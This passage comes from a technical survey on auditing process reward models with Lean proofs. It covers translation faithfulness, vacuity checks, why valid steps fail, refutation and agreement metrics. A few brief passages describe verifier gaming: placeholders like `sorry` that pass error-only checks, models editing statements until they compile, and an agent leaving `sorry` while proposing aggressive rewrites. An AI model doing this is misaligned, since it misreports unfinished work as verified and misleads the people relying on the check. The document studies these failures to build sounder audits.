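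| "So *x* = 3." (valid) | If *x*² = *x* + 6, then *x* = 3. | dropped condition | false, because *x* could be −2 |

The second row assumes a number that is both positive and negative. No such number exists, so Lean could prove any conclusion. Real cases are harder to notice. Mei and Douglas (2026) describe one in *Beyond LLM Judge*, from their own project to formalize a standard reference work on mathematical functions. The source lists the zeros of a certain function in order of absolute value. The Lean statement assumed that the *real parts* of the zeros increase along the list. No such list exists, because there are zeros with real parts arbitrarily close to 0, so none can come first. Every language-model judge in their comparison accepted the translation, and Lean accepted the proof.

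They caught the mistake with what they call a vacuity check, which replaces the theorem's conclusion with an arbitrary placeholder and reruns the same proof. If Lean still accepts the proof, it never depended on the conclusion, most likely because the hypotheses contradict each other. The check needs a finished proof, so an auditor can run it only on steps that passed, but those are the steps where an impossible hypothesis can make a pass meaningless.

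Lean's arithmetic can also cause translation errors, which Ammanamanchi and colleagues document at length. Lean defines division by zero as zero, and subtraction on the natural numbers stops at zero. If a translator uses natural numbers where the problem needs integers, Lean can accept a wrong step and reject a correct one. For example, "3 − 5 = 0" becomes a theorem, and "3 − 5 + 5 = 3" becomes false because the left side comes out as 5.

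### Stronger, weaker and incomparable statements

The direction of a translation error determines what it does to an audit. Suppose a step means "for every *x*, if *A*(*x*) then *G*(*x*)" and its formal version is "for every *x*, if *A′*(*x*) then *G′*(*x*)". The formal version is at least as strong as the step if, for every *x*,

$$A(x) \Rightarrow A'(x) \quad\text{and}\quad G'(x) \Rightarrow G(x).$$

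The formal statement assumes no more than the step does and concludes no less, so any proof of it yields a proof of the step. *FYAN* (Zhao, Zou and colleagues, 2026) uses a more general form of this rule in a system for formalizing whole documents. By default, the system sends altered statements back for repair. If a user lowers the threshold, the system can accept an altered statement, but only with a Lean proof that it implies a version that matches the source.

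Adding a hypothesis makes a theorem weaker, since it then covers fewer cases, and dropping one makes it stronger. Ammanamanchi and colleagues get this backwards when they group missing hypotheses with omissions that leave a statement "weaker than intended" and easier to prove. Their first example is a ProofNet exercise about linear maps whose Lean version omits the assumption that the space is finite-dimensional. They describe the assumption as essential, but the result also holds for infinite-dimensional spaces, so the Lean statement is stronger than the exercise and still true. A missing condition makes a correct step fail the check only when the step needs that condition.

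Here is what an auditor can conclude about a step in each case:

| Formal statement | Lean proves it | Lean proves it false |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same meaning as the step | step is valid | step is invalid |
| Stronger | step is valid | no conclusion |
| Weaker | no conclusion | step is invalid |
| Incomparable | no conclusion | no conclusion |

An incorrect step can pass the check if its formal statement is too weak, and a correct step can fail if the statement is too strong. "Incomparable" covers translations where neither the original nor the formal statement implies the other, such as one that drops a needed hypothesis and loses half of the conclusion.

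Wang and colleagues offer a much finer classification, with 28 types of error in three groups, based on a review of about 2,000 mismatched pairs. Semantic errors change the mathematics, for example by swapping "for all" and "there exists". Constraint errors misstate the conditions, such as the range of a variable. Implementation errors come from Lean's own conventions, such as the subtraction rule. The list is helpful for finding and repairing mistakes but suits an audit less well, because its category of premise errors includes both missing and redundant premises, which skew an audit's result in opposite directions. The accompanying dataset also can't be used to estimate how common each type is, because Claude Sonnet 4 inserted the errors on purpose.

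### How often the statements are unfaithful

ProofNet has the most informative numbers because they include the direction of the error. Mei and Douglas used 367 ProofNet statements, with labels from another audit, *Ground False* by An and colleagues (2026).

| Verdict on the ProofNet statement | Number | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Faithful | 163 | 44% |
| Stronger than the source | 75 | 20% |
| Weaker than the source | 55 | 15% |
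| Incomparable | 64 | 17% |
| Source ambiguous or wrong | 10 | 3% |

Fewer than half of the statements in the original ProofNet are faithful. A proof of a stronger statement also proves the original, so if the labels are right, a Lean proof would establish the informal claim for the first two rows, or 65% of the statements. It would not do so for the 32% that are weaker or incomparable. Researchers have since released corrected versions of ProofNet.

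Automatic checks find only a small part of this. Ammanamanchi and colleagues wrote programs that search Lean statements for counterexamples, contradictory hypotheses and risky arithmetic, and ran them on 13 versions of five benchmarks. In the original ProofNet, the programs produced 82 warnings but only five proven defects. Across all 13 versions, there were 4,833 warnings and 398 proven defects. Dividing these totals by the number of problems would not give an error rate, because the versions overlap and one statement can trigger several warnings. Half of the proven defects (199) occur because ProverBench uses axioms where it shouldn't, which allows a prover to "solve" a problem by citing an axiom that asserts it.

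Language models have the opposite weakness. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 caught 91% of the errors that Ammanamanchi and colleagues asked it to look for, but only 24% of the errors it flagged were real. It may have done badly partly because their test had it judge each problem separately for six types of error.

Human labels aren't a fixed standard either. ConsistencyCheck contains expert-labelled pairs of informal and formal statements from miniF2F and ProofNet. Zhao and colleagues rechecked 300 of these pairs, half labelled consistent and half inconsistent, against one explicit criterion. They moved 56 of the 150 consistent pairs to inconsistent and none the other way. If the new criterion is reasonable, the formal statement differed in meaning from the informal one in more than a third of the pairs that experts had passed. A model that judged each pair directly caught 82% of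 the inconsistent pairs under the old labels but only 64% under the new ones. Their own structured method fell from 87% to 78%. The method's smaller drop is only weak evidence that it is better, since the new criterion comes from the same paper.

#### What happens when models translate

*Reliable Evaluation and Benchmarks for Statement Autoformalization* (2024) assembled ProofNetVerif, a collection of 3,752 model translations with manual labels. Only 1,142 (30%) matched the original in meaning. In *Beyond Compilation* (2026), Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues separate translations that compile from those that are also faithful. They had eight systems translate 227 statements from four university textbooks into Lean, and accepted a translation if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness.

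The best system tested was a GPT-5.2 agent that could search Lean's library and read Lean's error messages. It produced 198 statements that compiled, and the two judges accepted 131. Three blinded human reviewers then examined all 67 rejected statements and, by majority vote, confirmed 54 as mistranslations and found 13 faithful. A separate expert checked a sample of 70 accepted statements and confirmed that 67 were faithful. If the rest of the accepted statements are similar, about 60 of the 198 compiled statements, or 30%, were unfaithful.

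Most of the agent's improvement in compile rate came from seeing error messages, but nearly half of the additional statements that compiled failed the faithfulness test. A model that keeps editing until its statement compiles can end up with one that no longer matches the original claim. Any audit that lets the translator retry has this risk, although retrying after a syntax error is probably less risky than retrying after a failed proof.

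Newer models translate much better. GPT-5.2 accepted 83% of the statements that GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each wrote in a single attempt, compared with 21% of those it wrote itself, also in one attempt. A follow-up review attributed only four of the 54 rejections to translation errors and most of the rest to misjudgements by GPT-5.2. The reviewers were GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, so Claude Opus 5.5 was partly reviewing its own work, and they did not check the accepted statements for errors. Even so, someone who starts an audit today can expect far better translations than those GPT-4o wrote for FormalStep.

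Some disagreement will remain however good the translator is. In one sample from *Beyond Compilation*, each pair of the three human reviewers agreed on between 76% and 91% of the statements. In one case they disagreed over whether a translation had to state a property explicitly when the object's type already guaranteed it. The study also flags 18 of the 227 textbook statements as false as written or missing context.

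#### What happens when experts translate

Browning, Ledvinka and colleagues (2026), in *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics*, wrote 50 Lean statements by hand over ten months. Each states the main theorem of a recent paper in the *Annals*, a top mathematics journal. They mostly chose theorems that were easy to state with definitions already in Lean's library, and reviewed every statement in depth.

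After that review, Browning and colleagues ran three rounds of AI audits, two with Claude Fable 5 and one with GPT-5.6 Sol. The models found mistakes in 11 of the 50 formalizations. For another seven, the formalization was fine but the published theorem lacked an assumption, usually a trivial one. For example, one paper bounds a positive quantity by a multiple of log *ℓ*, which fails when *ℓ* = 1 because log 1 = 0, but the paper never states that *ℓ* must be at least 2. Browning and colleagues fixed all these problems before release, and nobody has reported another mistake since. Since 22% of the formalizations had mistakes even after careful review by specialists, datasets that got less attention may also contain many errors.

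Mistakes also continue to surface after publication in FormalConjectures, a public repository that consists mainly of open problems. In October 2026 it held 3,604 formal statements, and its maintainers had merged 511 fixes for mistranslations. These counts don't imply an error rate of 14%, because one statement can need several fixes and one fix can cover several statements.

#### What happens with single steps

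These audits all concern whole statements, and there is much less evidence on single steps. Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini compare each FormalStep statement with the step it came from, and it rated 80.9% of them good, 0.4% fair and 18.6% poor. For comparison, they cite figures of 93.5% for Lean Workbook and 72% for FormL4, which Lu and colleagues built for training translators. GPT-4o-mini was a small model even in 2024, and the other audits suggest that much stronger judges still miss errors. The number of poor translations (5,733) is almost the same as the number of unproved statements (5,792), but we can't tell from the totals whether these are the same statements, and some of the poor translations may well have been proved.

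Steps should also be harder to translate than theorems in one respect, because the translator has to choose which earlier facts to include as premises. Including too many makes the formal statement too weak, and leaving out one that the step needs makes it too strong.

### What translation errors do to the disagreement rate

Suppose a PRM is perfect and the prover never fails on a true statement. An auditor checks 1,000 steps, of which 900 are valid and 100 are not. In 5% of cases the translation is so strong that the formal statement is false whether or not the step is valid, and in another 5% it is so weak that Lean accepts it either way. The formal check then rejects 45 valid steps and passes 5 invalid ones, so the measured disagreement rate is 5% even though the PRM made no mistakes.

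The two kinds of error are equally common here, but the first produces nine times as many disagreements because most steps are valid. It also makes the PRM look too lenient, since the PRM gives high scores to steps that the formal check rejects. Of the 140 rejected steps, 45 (32%) are valid. Translations that are too weak make a good PRM look too harsh, and they can also hide its real mistakes. If the PRM gives an invalid step a high score and the translation is too weak, the PRM and the formal check agree, so an auditor who reviews only the disagreements will never find the mistake.

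Ammanamanchi and colleagues found that repairing benchmarks can raise or lower provers' success rates. They corrected 20 statements that were impossible to prove as written. Two provers had solved none of these before the corrections; afterward, one solved three and the other solved two. When the team compared ProofNet with a version in which people had repaired statements that were too weak, the provers' success rates were lower on the repaired version. A benchmark can contain both kinds of error, and their effects on the overall success rate partly cancel. The same could happen in a PRM audit, where a plausible disagreement rate might hide many errors of both kinds.

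An auditor can discard doubtful translations before counting. Mei and Douglas screen statements with a language-model review, a back-translation, the vacuity check and a numerical test that evaluates formulas at sample points. On ProofNet, 9.2% of the statements that passed their screen were unfaithful, compared with 14.8% of those that passed GPT-5.5 alone. The screen also rejected 14.7% of the faithful statements, compared with 8.0% for GPT-5.5. On their own dataset of mathematical functions, it rejected 45% of the correct statements.

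Losing good translations matters less in an audit than in a formal library, because solutions contain plenty of steps to sample from. The bigger concern is that the screen may mostly remove long or unusual arguments. The remaining sample would then consist of easy algebra, where a PRM and Lean are most likely to agree. An auditor should report how many steps the screen removed, by topic and difficulty, along with the disagreement rate on the remaining steps.

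## When a proof assistant rejects a step, is the step wrong?

If every formal statement matched its step perfectly, an accepted proof would establish the step, but a rejected proof would still establish very little, because a valid step can have any number of failed proofs.

*VERITAS* (2026), which describes a system that searches for Lean proofs, includes an example of Lean rejecting a correct step. The task is to show that if a whole number *n* is greater than 10 and is both a perfect square and a perfect cube, then *n* is at least 64. The proof supposes that *n* is less than 64. If *n* = *x*², then *x* must be less than 8, and if *n* = *t*³, then *t* must be less than 4. Both claims are true, and the model tried to prove both with `nlinarith`, a tactic that automates reasoning about inequalities. Lean accepted the first and rejected the second, and all five attempts failed at that point.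 The system then proved *t* < 4 from the fact that a larger number has a larger cube, and Lean accepted it. Anyone who had labelled the steps from Lean's results after the first five attempts would have marked a correct step wrong.

### Why valid steps fail

A proof assistant can also reject a correct step for reasons other than weak automation. In one proof attempt from the LeanPRM project, the task is to show that if *d* divides *n*, then 2^*d* − 1 divides 2^*n* − 1. The attempt correctly uses the fact that *x* − *y* divides *x*^*m* − *y*^*m*, but the Lean line names the library theorem in a form that the installed version of the library doesn't accept. Lean rejects the line, and under the first-error convention that step and the two correct steps after it count as incorrect.

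A line can also fail because it supplies a natural number where a theorem requires a real number, because it applies an equation in the wrong direction, or because Lean times out. *Evaluation of LLMs for Mathematical Formalization in Lean* (2026) has an error category for proofs that continue after closing every goal. Lean reports an error for the extra line, although the proof was already complete.

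Some of these causes are very common. *VeriSoftBench* (2026), a benchmark for verifying software in Lean, classifies Gemini 3 Pro's failed attempts by Lean's first error message. In about 49% of them, that error was a reference to a name that didn't exist. The share is probably lower in school algebra, because software projects define many names of their own. *CAM-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in applied mathematics, attributes about half of the language models' failures to types and formal representation. It also finds that isolated syntax errors are rare, so correcting the syntax alone would fix few of these proofs.

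### Two audits of LeanPRM's labels

Error messages don't show how many of the failed steps were sound. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues checked this for the steps that LeanPRM labels incorrect. LeanPRM's second model judges whether each failure is a reasoning error and, if so, assigns it to one of ten classes. Six are mathematical: a false algebraic identity, an invalid inequality bound, a wrong example or construction, a mistake about divisibility, a missing case or condition, and an unjustified assumption. The other four are formalization-side failures, which arise from the encoding: a library theorem applied where its formal hypotheses don't hold, a rewrite in the wrong direction, automation that can't close its goal, and "other".

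Claude Opus 5 was the judge in two blind audits. In the first, it read 100 whole proofs without seeing their labels and identified the first incorrect step, if any, in each. It gave a usable answer for 99 of them.

| LeanPRM's label | Proofs | Judge found an error | Judge found no error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 52 | 1 | 51 |
| Incorrect | 47 | 27 | 20 |

The judge thus disputed 2% of the positive labels and 43% of the negative ones.

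In the second audit, the judge saw one flagged step at a time, with the problem and the preceding steps, and decided whether the step was true and adequately justified. The audit covered 30 flagged steps from each of six classes.

| Class of the first error | Share of incorrect proofs | Steps judged sound |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong rewrite direction (formalization) | 2.7% | 28 of 30 |
| Theorem misapplication (formalization) | 9.2% | 26 of 30 |
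| Other (formalization) | 9.5% | 26 of 30 |
| Automation misuse (formalization) | 13.4% | 23 of 30 |
| Unjustified assumption (mathematical) | 21.3% | 13 of 30 |
| Invalid inequality bound (mathematical) | 11.3% | 13 of 30 |

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues therefore removed every proof whose first failure was formalization-side. This eliminated about 36% of the incorrect proofs and reduced the collection from 13,007 proofs to 10,634. Removing these proofs was safer than relabelling them as correct, because the judge found fault with 17 of the 120 formalization-side steps.

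The remaining negative labels are still noisy. If the rate of 13 in 30 held for all 4,264 remaining incorrect proofs, about 1,850 would have a sound step marked as their first error. The abstract's claim that the negative labels "mark errors in the mathematics" is too strong. The paper later acknowledges that most of the disputed steps are correct but failed in Lean for formal reasons, and that the second model misclassified these failures as mathematical errors.

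The second model's instructions help explain why this happens. They allow it to repair punctuation or a renamed theorem, but not to swap one tactic for another or add a hint. In the *t* < 4 example above, the mathematics is right but the tactic is too weak. The instructions rule out "repair", and neither "correct" nor "discard" fits, so only "reasoning error" is left. The filter then catches the mistake only if the model picks the right class.

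A label can also mark the wrong step of a proof that does contain an error. One theorem in LeanPRM's test set states that among any 1,985 different natural numbers whose prime factors are all below 26, some four have a product that is a perfect fourth power. Nine primes are below 26, so each number's factorization has nine exponents, which gives 512 possible patterns of odd and even exponents. Step 5 of the attempted proof repeatedly removes two numbers with the same pattern, whose product is a perfect square, and concludes that *n* numbers yield at least (*n* − 512)/2 pairs.

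Lean rejected step 5, which is classed as an "unjustified assumption". But the count in that step seems right, because any 513 numbers must include two with the same pattern, and each pair uses up only two numbers. The error is in step 6, which counts the pairs by the square roots of their products. Two pairs can share a root, as 1 × 16 and 2 × 8 do, so there may be fewer roots than pairs. The Lean version of step 5 appears to count roots already, which would explain why Lean rejected it. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both marked step 6 as the first error, and the benchmark counts both answers as wrong.

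#### How far to trust the audits

One weakness of the audits is that Opus 5 was the only judge, and it can miss errors. A judge that misses many errors would also produce the first audit's pattern of few disputes over positive labels and many over negative ones. The second audit is harder to explain this way, because the same judge found fault with 57% of the mathematical steps and only 14% of the formalization-side ones.

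The samples are also small. With 13 of 30 steps judged sound, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 27% to 61%. Four mathematical classes, which contain roughly half of the remaining incorrect proofs, had no second audit. Their labels may well be more accurate, since a false algebraic identity is easier to confirm than an unjustified assumption.

The wording of the second audit's prompt may have biased the result in either direction. It described the step as one that a proof checker had flagged as incorrect, which could have made the judge harsher. It also set the standard at what a strong grader would accept, and a step can meet that standard while omitting a detail that Lean needs.

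### Steps that Lean accepts without a proof

The opposite fault is also possible. A model can write this line in the middle of a proof:

```lean
have h : t < 4 := by sorry
```

If a proof step is replaced with the word `sorry`, Lean gives only a warning, so a script that looks for errors would label the step correct. The word `admit` has the same effect. The system in *Ax-Prover* (2025) therefore counts a proof as verified only if Lean reports no errors and neither word appears in the file.

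LeanPRM's prompt forbade placeholders, but no filter enforced this in the original proofs. In the dataset, 605 proofs (6%) contain `sorry`, `admit` or `native_decide`, though `native_decide` is a real proof method, not a placeholder. The one correct proof with an explicit `sorry` stayed in the training set. A text search found no explicit placeholders in the correct proofs of the validation and test sets.

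That search can mislabel a step as "correct" if an incorrect proof contains `sorry` before its first error. The paper doesn't report how often this happens. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also didn't check transitive dependencies, the theorems that a proof relies on indirectly. A text search of the proof can't find a placeholder in one of those theorems, but Lean's command for listing the axioms a theorem depends on can.

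A file can even compile because it contains nothing to prove. *Beyond Correctness* (2026) describes an automatic formalization system whose first run produced five empty files. After its developers required at least one substantive declaration, one file had a correct definition but no theorem, and a later one left out half of the statement. An auditor should fix each formal statement before the proof search starts, reject any proof that alters it, and then list the axioms.

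### Proving that a step is wrong

Because a failed proof is such weak evidence, the best way for an auditor to establish that a step is wrong is to prove its negation. Lean checks that proof like any other, so if the formal statement is faithful to the step, a refutation is as secure as an acceptance. *h1* (2026) describes a theorem-proving system whose prompt describes "I cannot prove it, so it must be false" as a fallacy. The prompt allows the model to switch to a disproof only if it has a counterexample that it can check in Lean or a rigorous proof of the negation.

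To refute a step, an auditor must negate the whole implication, not only its conclusion. Suppose a solution says, "*x*² = 9, so *x* = 3." The step is invalid because *x* could also be −3. An auditor who assumes *x*² = 9 and tries to prove *x* ≠ 3 will fail, because *x* could be 3. Proving the negation of the whole implication only requires one number that satisfies *x*² = 9 and isn't 3.

*h1* recommends this form, with every variable and assumption inside the negation. For the sign error in the earlier quadratic example, it looks like this:

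```lean
example : ¬ (∀ x : ℝ, 0 < x → x ^ 2 = x + 6 →
    (x + 3) * (x - 2) = 0) := by
  intro h
  have h3 := h 3 (by norm_num) (by norm_num)
  norm_num at h3
```

The proof supposes that the step holds for every *x* and applies it to *x* = 3. The number 3 meets both assumptions, but the product is 6, which is a contradiction.

*VeriLogic* (2026) uses the narrower negation because its logic problems require classifying a claim as true, false or unknown. It keeps the premises fixed and has one Lean target for the claim and another for its opposite. "Unknown" is a legitimate answer to such a problem, but a step in a solution is invalid if its premises neither prove nor disprove it.

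In *Does the Proof Prove It That Way?*, Mao, Zhong and colleagues (2026) use both kinds of refutation in Pistis, a system that formalizes the proofs in Euclid's *Elements* sentence by sentence. They tested it on an AI-written proof that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal. One sentence in that proof claimed that a certain angle was a right angle, and Pistis proved in Lean that it was not.

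Mao and colleagues list five possible reasons why Pistis can't complete a proof. The language model may be too weak, the reviewer who approved the formal outline may have made a mistake, the formal system for geometry may have limits, Euclid may have made a mistake, or the translator may have made one. Only the last two would be errors in the written proof.

They also distinguish errors from gaps, where a proof omits something without asserting anything false. For example, Euclid's proof of his theorem about two lines that cross inside a circle covers the cases where both lines or neither line passes through the centre, but not the case where only one does. The theorem is true, so nobody can refute it. Nor can anyone refute the unjustified step "The two roots add up to 1, so one of them is 3" if the formal version includes all of the problem's assumptions. If it includes only the stated reason,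 the roots 5 and −4 refute it.

Several other systems look for refutations. *Goedel-Prover-V2* (2025) tries to prove the negation of statements it couldn't solve. HERMES, from Ospanov and colleagues, tries to prove both a step and its negation, but returns "verification failed" both when the translation fails and when the proof search is unsuccessful. An auditor would need to separate these cases, because the first calls for a better translation and the second for a better prover.

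The system in *FaithSieve* returns "passed", "refuted" or "inconclusive", and treats a timeout after ten minutes as inconclusive. It attempts a proof if a model rates the claim as probably right, and a refutation if the model rates it as probably wrong. This saves computation, but the system can return "inconclusive" for a plausible false claim because it never tried to refute it. On the olympiad-level proofs, the full system wrongly flagged 14 of 153 correct proofs, compared with 33 when GPT-5.4 judged the proofs directly. Each missed 8 of the 197 incorrect proofs. The system also splits proofs into smaller pieces and reviews them in prose, so the improvement can't be attributed to Lean alone.

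Its check for faithful translations is weak, since it accepted 13 of the 20 statements that human experts considered unfaithful. The experts attributed the errors in these 13 to extra assumptions, weakened conclusions and trivial statements. Such errors make a statement easier to prove, so they mainly make the "passed" results less reliable.

When neither a proof nor a refutation turns up, the step remains undecided. *A Lean Formalization of Hamilton's Three-Manifold Theorem* (2026) warns that failing to find a counterexample is not evidence of truth. That is slightly too strong, since a long failed search should raise confidence in the step a little, but it is the right rule for assigning labels.

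Repeated failure to find a proof can still be a sign that the formal statement is false. In *AI4SLT* (2026), a project to formalize statistical learning theory, an AI agent kept leaving `sorry` in three proofs and proposing increasingly aggressive rewrites. A person eventually constructed counterexamples showing that the formal statements were false. Such failures are a good reason to recheck the translation and look for a counterexample before attempting more proofs.

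### Reporting three outcomes

An audit should therefore report how many steps Lean accepted, how many it refuted and how many remain undecided. Steps in Safe's "not proved" state should count as undecided. The proof-review template in *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* similarly separates "open" from "flawed" and has a field for evidence of the flaw.

A hypothetical set of 1,000 faithfully translated steps, 900 valid and 100 invalid, shows how the disagreement rate changes without this separation. The prover proves 80% of the valid steps and refutes 60% of the invalid ones. The PRM correctly labels 95% of the valid steps and 80% of the invalid ones, and these rates are the same for steps the prover can settle and steps it can't.

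| Formal outcome | Steps | PRM says correct | PRM says incorrect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Accepted | 720 | 684 | 36 |
| Refuted | 60 | 12 | 48 |
| Undecided | 220 | 179 | 41 |

The PRM is wrong about 65 of the 1,000 steps, or 6.5%. The auditor has to estimate this number from the table.

| Treatment of undecided steps | Disagreements | Steps counted | Disagreement rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
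| Leave them out | 48 | 780 | 6.2% |
| Count them as wrong | 227 | 1,000 | 22.7% |

Counting undecided steps as wrong more than triples the apparent error rate. Most of the extra disagreements are valid steps that the PRM labelled correctly and the prover couldn't prove. This way of counting would also reward a PRM for giving low scores to steps that are hard to prove in Lean, whether or not they are valid.

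Leaving out the undecided steps works well here only because the PRM is as accurate on them as on the steps the prover can settle. In practice, the undecided steps are likely to be harder, and the PRM may make more mistakes on them. Without any assumption about those steps, the auditor can say only that the PRM is wrong about between 48 (4.8%) and 268 (26.8%) of all the steps. A stronger prover would narrow that range, and so would having mathematicians check a random sample of the 220 undecided steps.

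## How often do learned step judgements disagree with machine-checked labels?

The best figures come from LeanPRM-Bench, a set of 200 prose proofs that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues kept out of the LeanPRM training data. Four leading commercial models disagreed with at least one Lean-derived step label on 20% to 28% of the proofs, and a small model trained on human labels disagreed on 40%. These are percentages of proofs, so the share of disputed steps is lower, perhaps much lower. Many of the disputed Lean-derived labels may also be wrong.

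All of these judges write out their reasoning before labelling. Nobody seems to have published a comparable figure for the more common kind of PRM, which only scores each step.

### Measuring agreement

One LeanPRM proof has six steps, and step 5 makes an unjustified claim about group elements. The first-error convention labels steps 1 to 4 correct and steps 5 and 6 incorrect. Here is how four possible judges would compare with those labels.

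| The judge … | Steps in dispute | Same first error? | All labels match? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| flags steps 5 and 6 | 0 of 6 | yes | yes |
| flags only step 5 | 1 of 6 | yes | no |
| flags only step 6 | 1 of 6 | no | no |
| accepts every step | 2 of 6 | no | no |

Each column shows one measure. The *per-step disagreement rate* is the share of steps on which the judge's and the checker's labels differ. *First-error accuracy* is the share of solutions in which both mark the same step as the first wrong one, or neither marks any step wrong. *Exact step-label accuracy* is the share of solutions in which every label matches. The judge that flags only step 5 and the judge that flags only step 6 have the same per-step disagreement rate, although only one found the mistake.

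If the judge also follows the first-error convention, first-error accuracy and exact accuracy are equal, because the position of the first error determines every label. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) defines the task this way, labelling a solution of *T* steps with a single number from 1 to *T* + 1, where *T* + 1 means no error. A footnote explains that once a step is wrong, it may be ambiguous whether later steps are correct.

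This ambiguity can distort an audit of a score-based PRM. To get all the scores in one pass, Kamoi and colleagues put the word "correct" after every step in the PRM's input. The PRM therefore scores step 6 with step 5 marked "correct", even if it gave step 5 a low score. An auditor who compared the step 6 score with a first-error label could count a disagreement partly caused by the input format.

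The disagreement rate also depends on the share of invalid steps in the test set. *Training Step-Level Reasoning Verifiers with Formal Verification Tools* (Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), the first version of the FoVer paper, describes a test set of 2,499 steps labelled by Isabelle, of which 13.8% are invalid, and another of 1,417 steps labelled by Z3, of which 45.2% are invalid. A judge that calls every step valid would disagree with 13.8% of the Isabelle labels and 45.2% of the Z3 labels. Its *balanced accuracy*, the average of its accuracy on valid steps and its accuracy on invalid ones, would be 50% on both sets. ProcessBench, the human-annotated test of finding first errors, instead uses F1, which it defines as the harmonic mean of the accuracy on correct solutions and the accuracy on flawed ones. A judge that accepts everything gets an F1 of 0.

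#### Turning scores into labels

Getting labels from a score-based PRM requires choosing a threshold, which can be difficult, as an example from the first FoVer paper shows. The problem asks how many weeks a 42 kg bag of rice will last if five people each eat 0.2 kg at lunch and at dinner. One solution correctly divides 42 by 14, the number of kilograms eaten per week, and the PRM gave that step 0.85. Another solution wrongly assumes three meals a day, and the PRM gave that step 0.89. Because the invalid step scored higher, no threshold labels both steps correctly. A threshold of 0.5 passes both, for example, and a threshold of 0.87 rejects only the valid one.

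AUROC shows how common such reversals are. It is the probability that a randomly chosen valid step scores higher than a randomly chosen invalid one. It doesn't require a threshold, but it doesn't show how often the PRM would be wrong at the threshold someone uses.

*Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) chooses the threshold for each of several models by finding the value that gives the highest F1 on the grade-school part of ProcessBench. The same search also picks the rule for interpreting the scores. One rule uses the change in score since the previous step instead of the score itself. This tuning is reasonable if the reported results come from other problems, although a threshold that suits grade-school arithmetic may not suit olympiad proofs. Tuning the threshold on the audited steps themselves will make the PRM look better than it is.

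### From whole proofs to single steps

Proofs in LeanPRM have 14.3 steps on average. Suppose a judge labels each step correctly with probability *p*, independently of the others. Its exact accuracy would then be *p* multiplied by itself 14.3 times. The model trained on human labels has an exact accuracy of 60.3%, which gives

$$p = 0.603^{1/14.3} \approx 0.965.$$

So the same judge could disagree with the labels on 39.7% of proofs but only 3.5% of steps.

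The judge's errors aren't independent, however. If the first error in a 14-step proof is in step 5, a judge that flags it one step late mislabels one step, while a judge that misses it mislabels ten. The per-step disagreement rate would be 2.8% if each disputed proof contained only one disputed step, and 39.7% if every step in those proofs were disputed. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues report only exact accuracy for the benchmark, so the true rate could be anywhere in that range.

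At the same step accuracy, exact accuracy is also lower for longer proofs. A judge with an independent 96.5% chance of being right on each step would match all the labels in 84% of five-step solutions but only 34% of thirty-step ones. Exact accuracies on datasets with different solution lengths are therefore not comparable.

### Results on LeanPRM-Bench

Half of the 200 proofs in LeanPRM-Bench have every step labelled "correct". In the other half, Lean rejected a step and a language model attributed the failure to the mathematics. Thirty of the original incorrect proofs turned out to have failed because of problems with the formalization, so Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replaced them and tested every judge on the replacements.

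Each judge gets the theorem and the numbered prose steps, without any Lean code. It writes out its reasoning, labels every step and gives an overall verdict. Under the instructions, every step after an incorrect one is also incorrect. An answer in the wrong format counts as a disagreement.

Unlike the usual PRM, these judges produce labels but no scores. *ScalePRM* (2025) distinguishes between PRMs that output only a list of labels and PRMs that write a rationale before each label. The LeanPRM judges are closer to the second kind, but they reason about the whole proof before giving all the labels together.

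Three of the judges in the table below are versions of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues trained for 500 reinforcement learning updates. They used the same recipe for each version but changed the data: human labels from PRM800K, Lean-derived labels from LeanPRM, or ordinary mathematics problems with a reward for the right final answer.

| Judge | Proofs with every label matching | Proofs in dispute |
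| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained | 48.2% | 51.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained to solve problems | 48.3% | 51.7% |
| *Calling every step correct* | *50.0%* | *50.0%* |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on PRM800K | 60.3% | 39.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.7% | 28.3% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained on LeanPRM | 74.7% | 25.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.3% | 24.7% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 80.3% | 19.7% |

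The row in italics isn't from the paper but follows from half of the proofs being correct. It makes the low scores easier to interpret. Untrained Qwen3-4B does slightly worse than a judge that never reads the proof, and training on 32,000 human-labelled PRM800K solutions raises it only ten points above that level.

Training on Lean-derived labels adds another 14.4 points, which puts a very small model among the commercial ones. Some of that gain is probably real skill, and a later section covers whether it transfers to other benchmarks. But the training and benchmark proofs come from the same pipeline, so the model could also learn the pipeline's labelling patterns, whereas the commercial models received only instructions.

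Differences of a few points mean little here. When Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues repeated each test, the standard deviation of the scores was less than two points, but that doesn't include the sampling error from using a particular set of 200 proofs. For a score near 75%, sampling error alone gives a 95% margin of error of about six points either way. Comparisons between judges are somewhat more precise because all the judges read the same proofs.

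Claude Sonnet 5 has the lowest score of the commercial models and wrote most of the proofs in LeanPRM. It may have trouble detecting its own mistakes, but this is hard to tell from one model.

### Proofs that all four commercial models mislabel

In the first run of each commercial model, all four disagreed with the labels on the same 26 proofs and agreed with them on 128. They split on the other 46. If the models' disagreements with the labels were independent, the expected number shared by all four would be less than one. Some overlap is natural because some proofs are harder than others, but wrong labels or labelling rules the models weren't given would also produce it.

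Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues compared these results with another Qwen3-4B model's, which they trained for longer and partly on earlier versions of their data. This model scored 78.7% on the whole benchmark. That figure may be slightly inflated, because they chose one of its checkpoints using a validation set that contained 17 of the proofs now in the benchmark. The model labelled eight of the 26 proofs exactly as the benchmark does (six incorrect proofs and two correct ones).

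The paper prints two of the eight. One is the previous section's proof about 1,985 numbers with small prime factors, where Lean rejected step 5 but the mistake seems to be in step 6. Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 accepted the whole proof. The longer-trained model marked step 5 as wrong and got credit for matching a label that is probably wrong.

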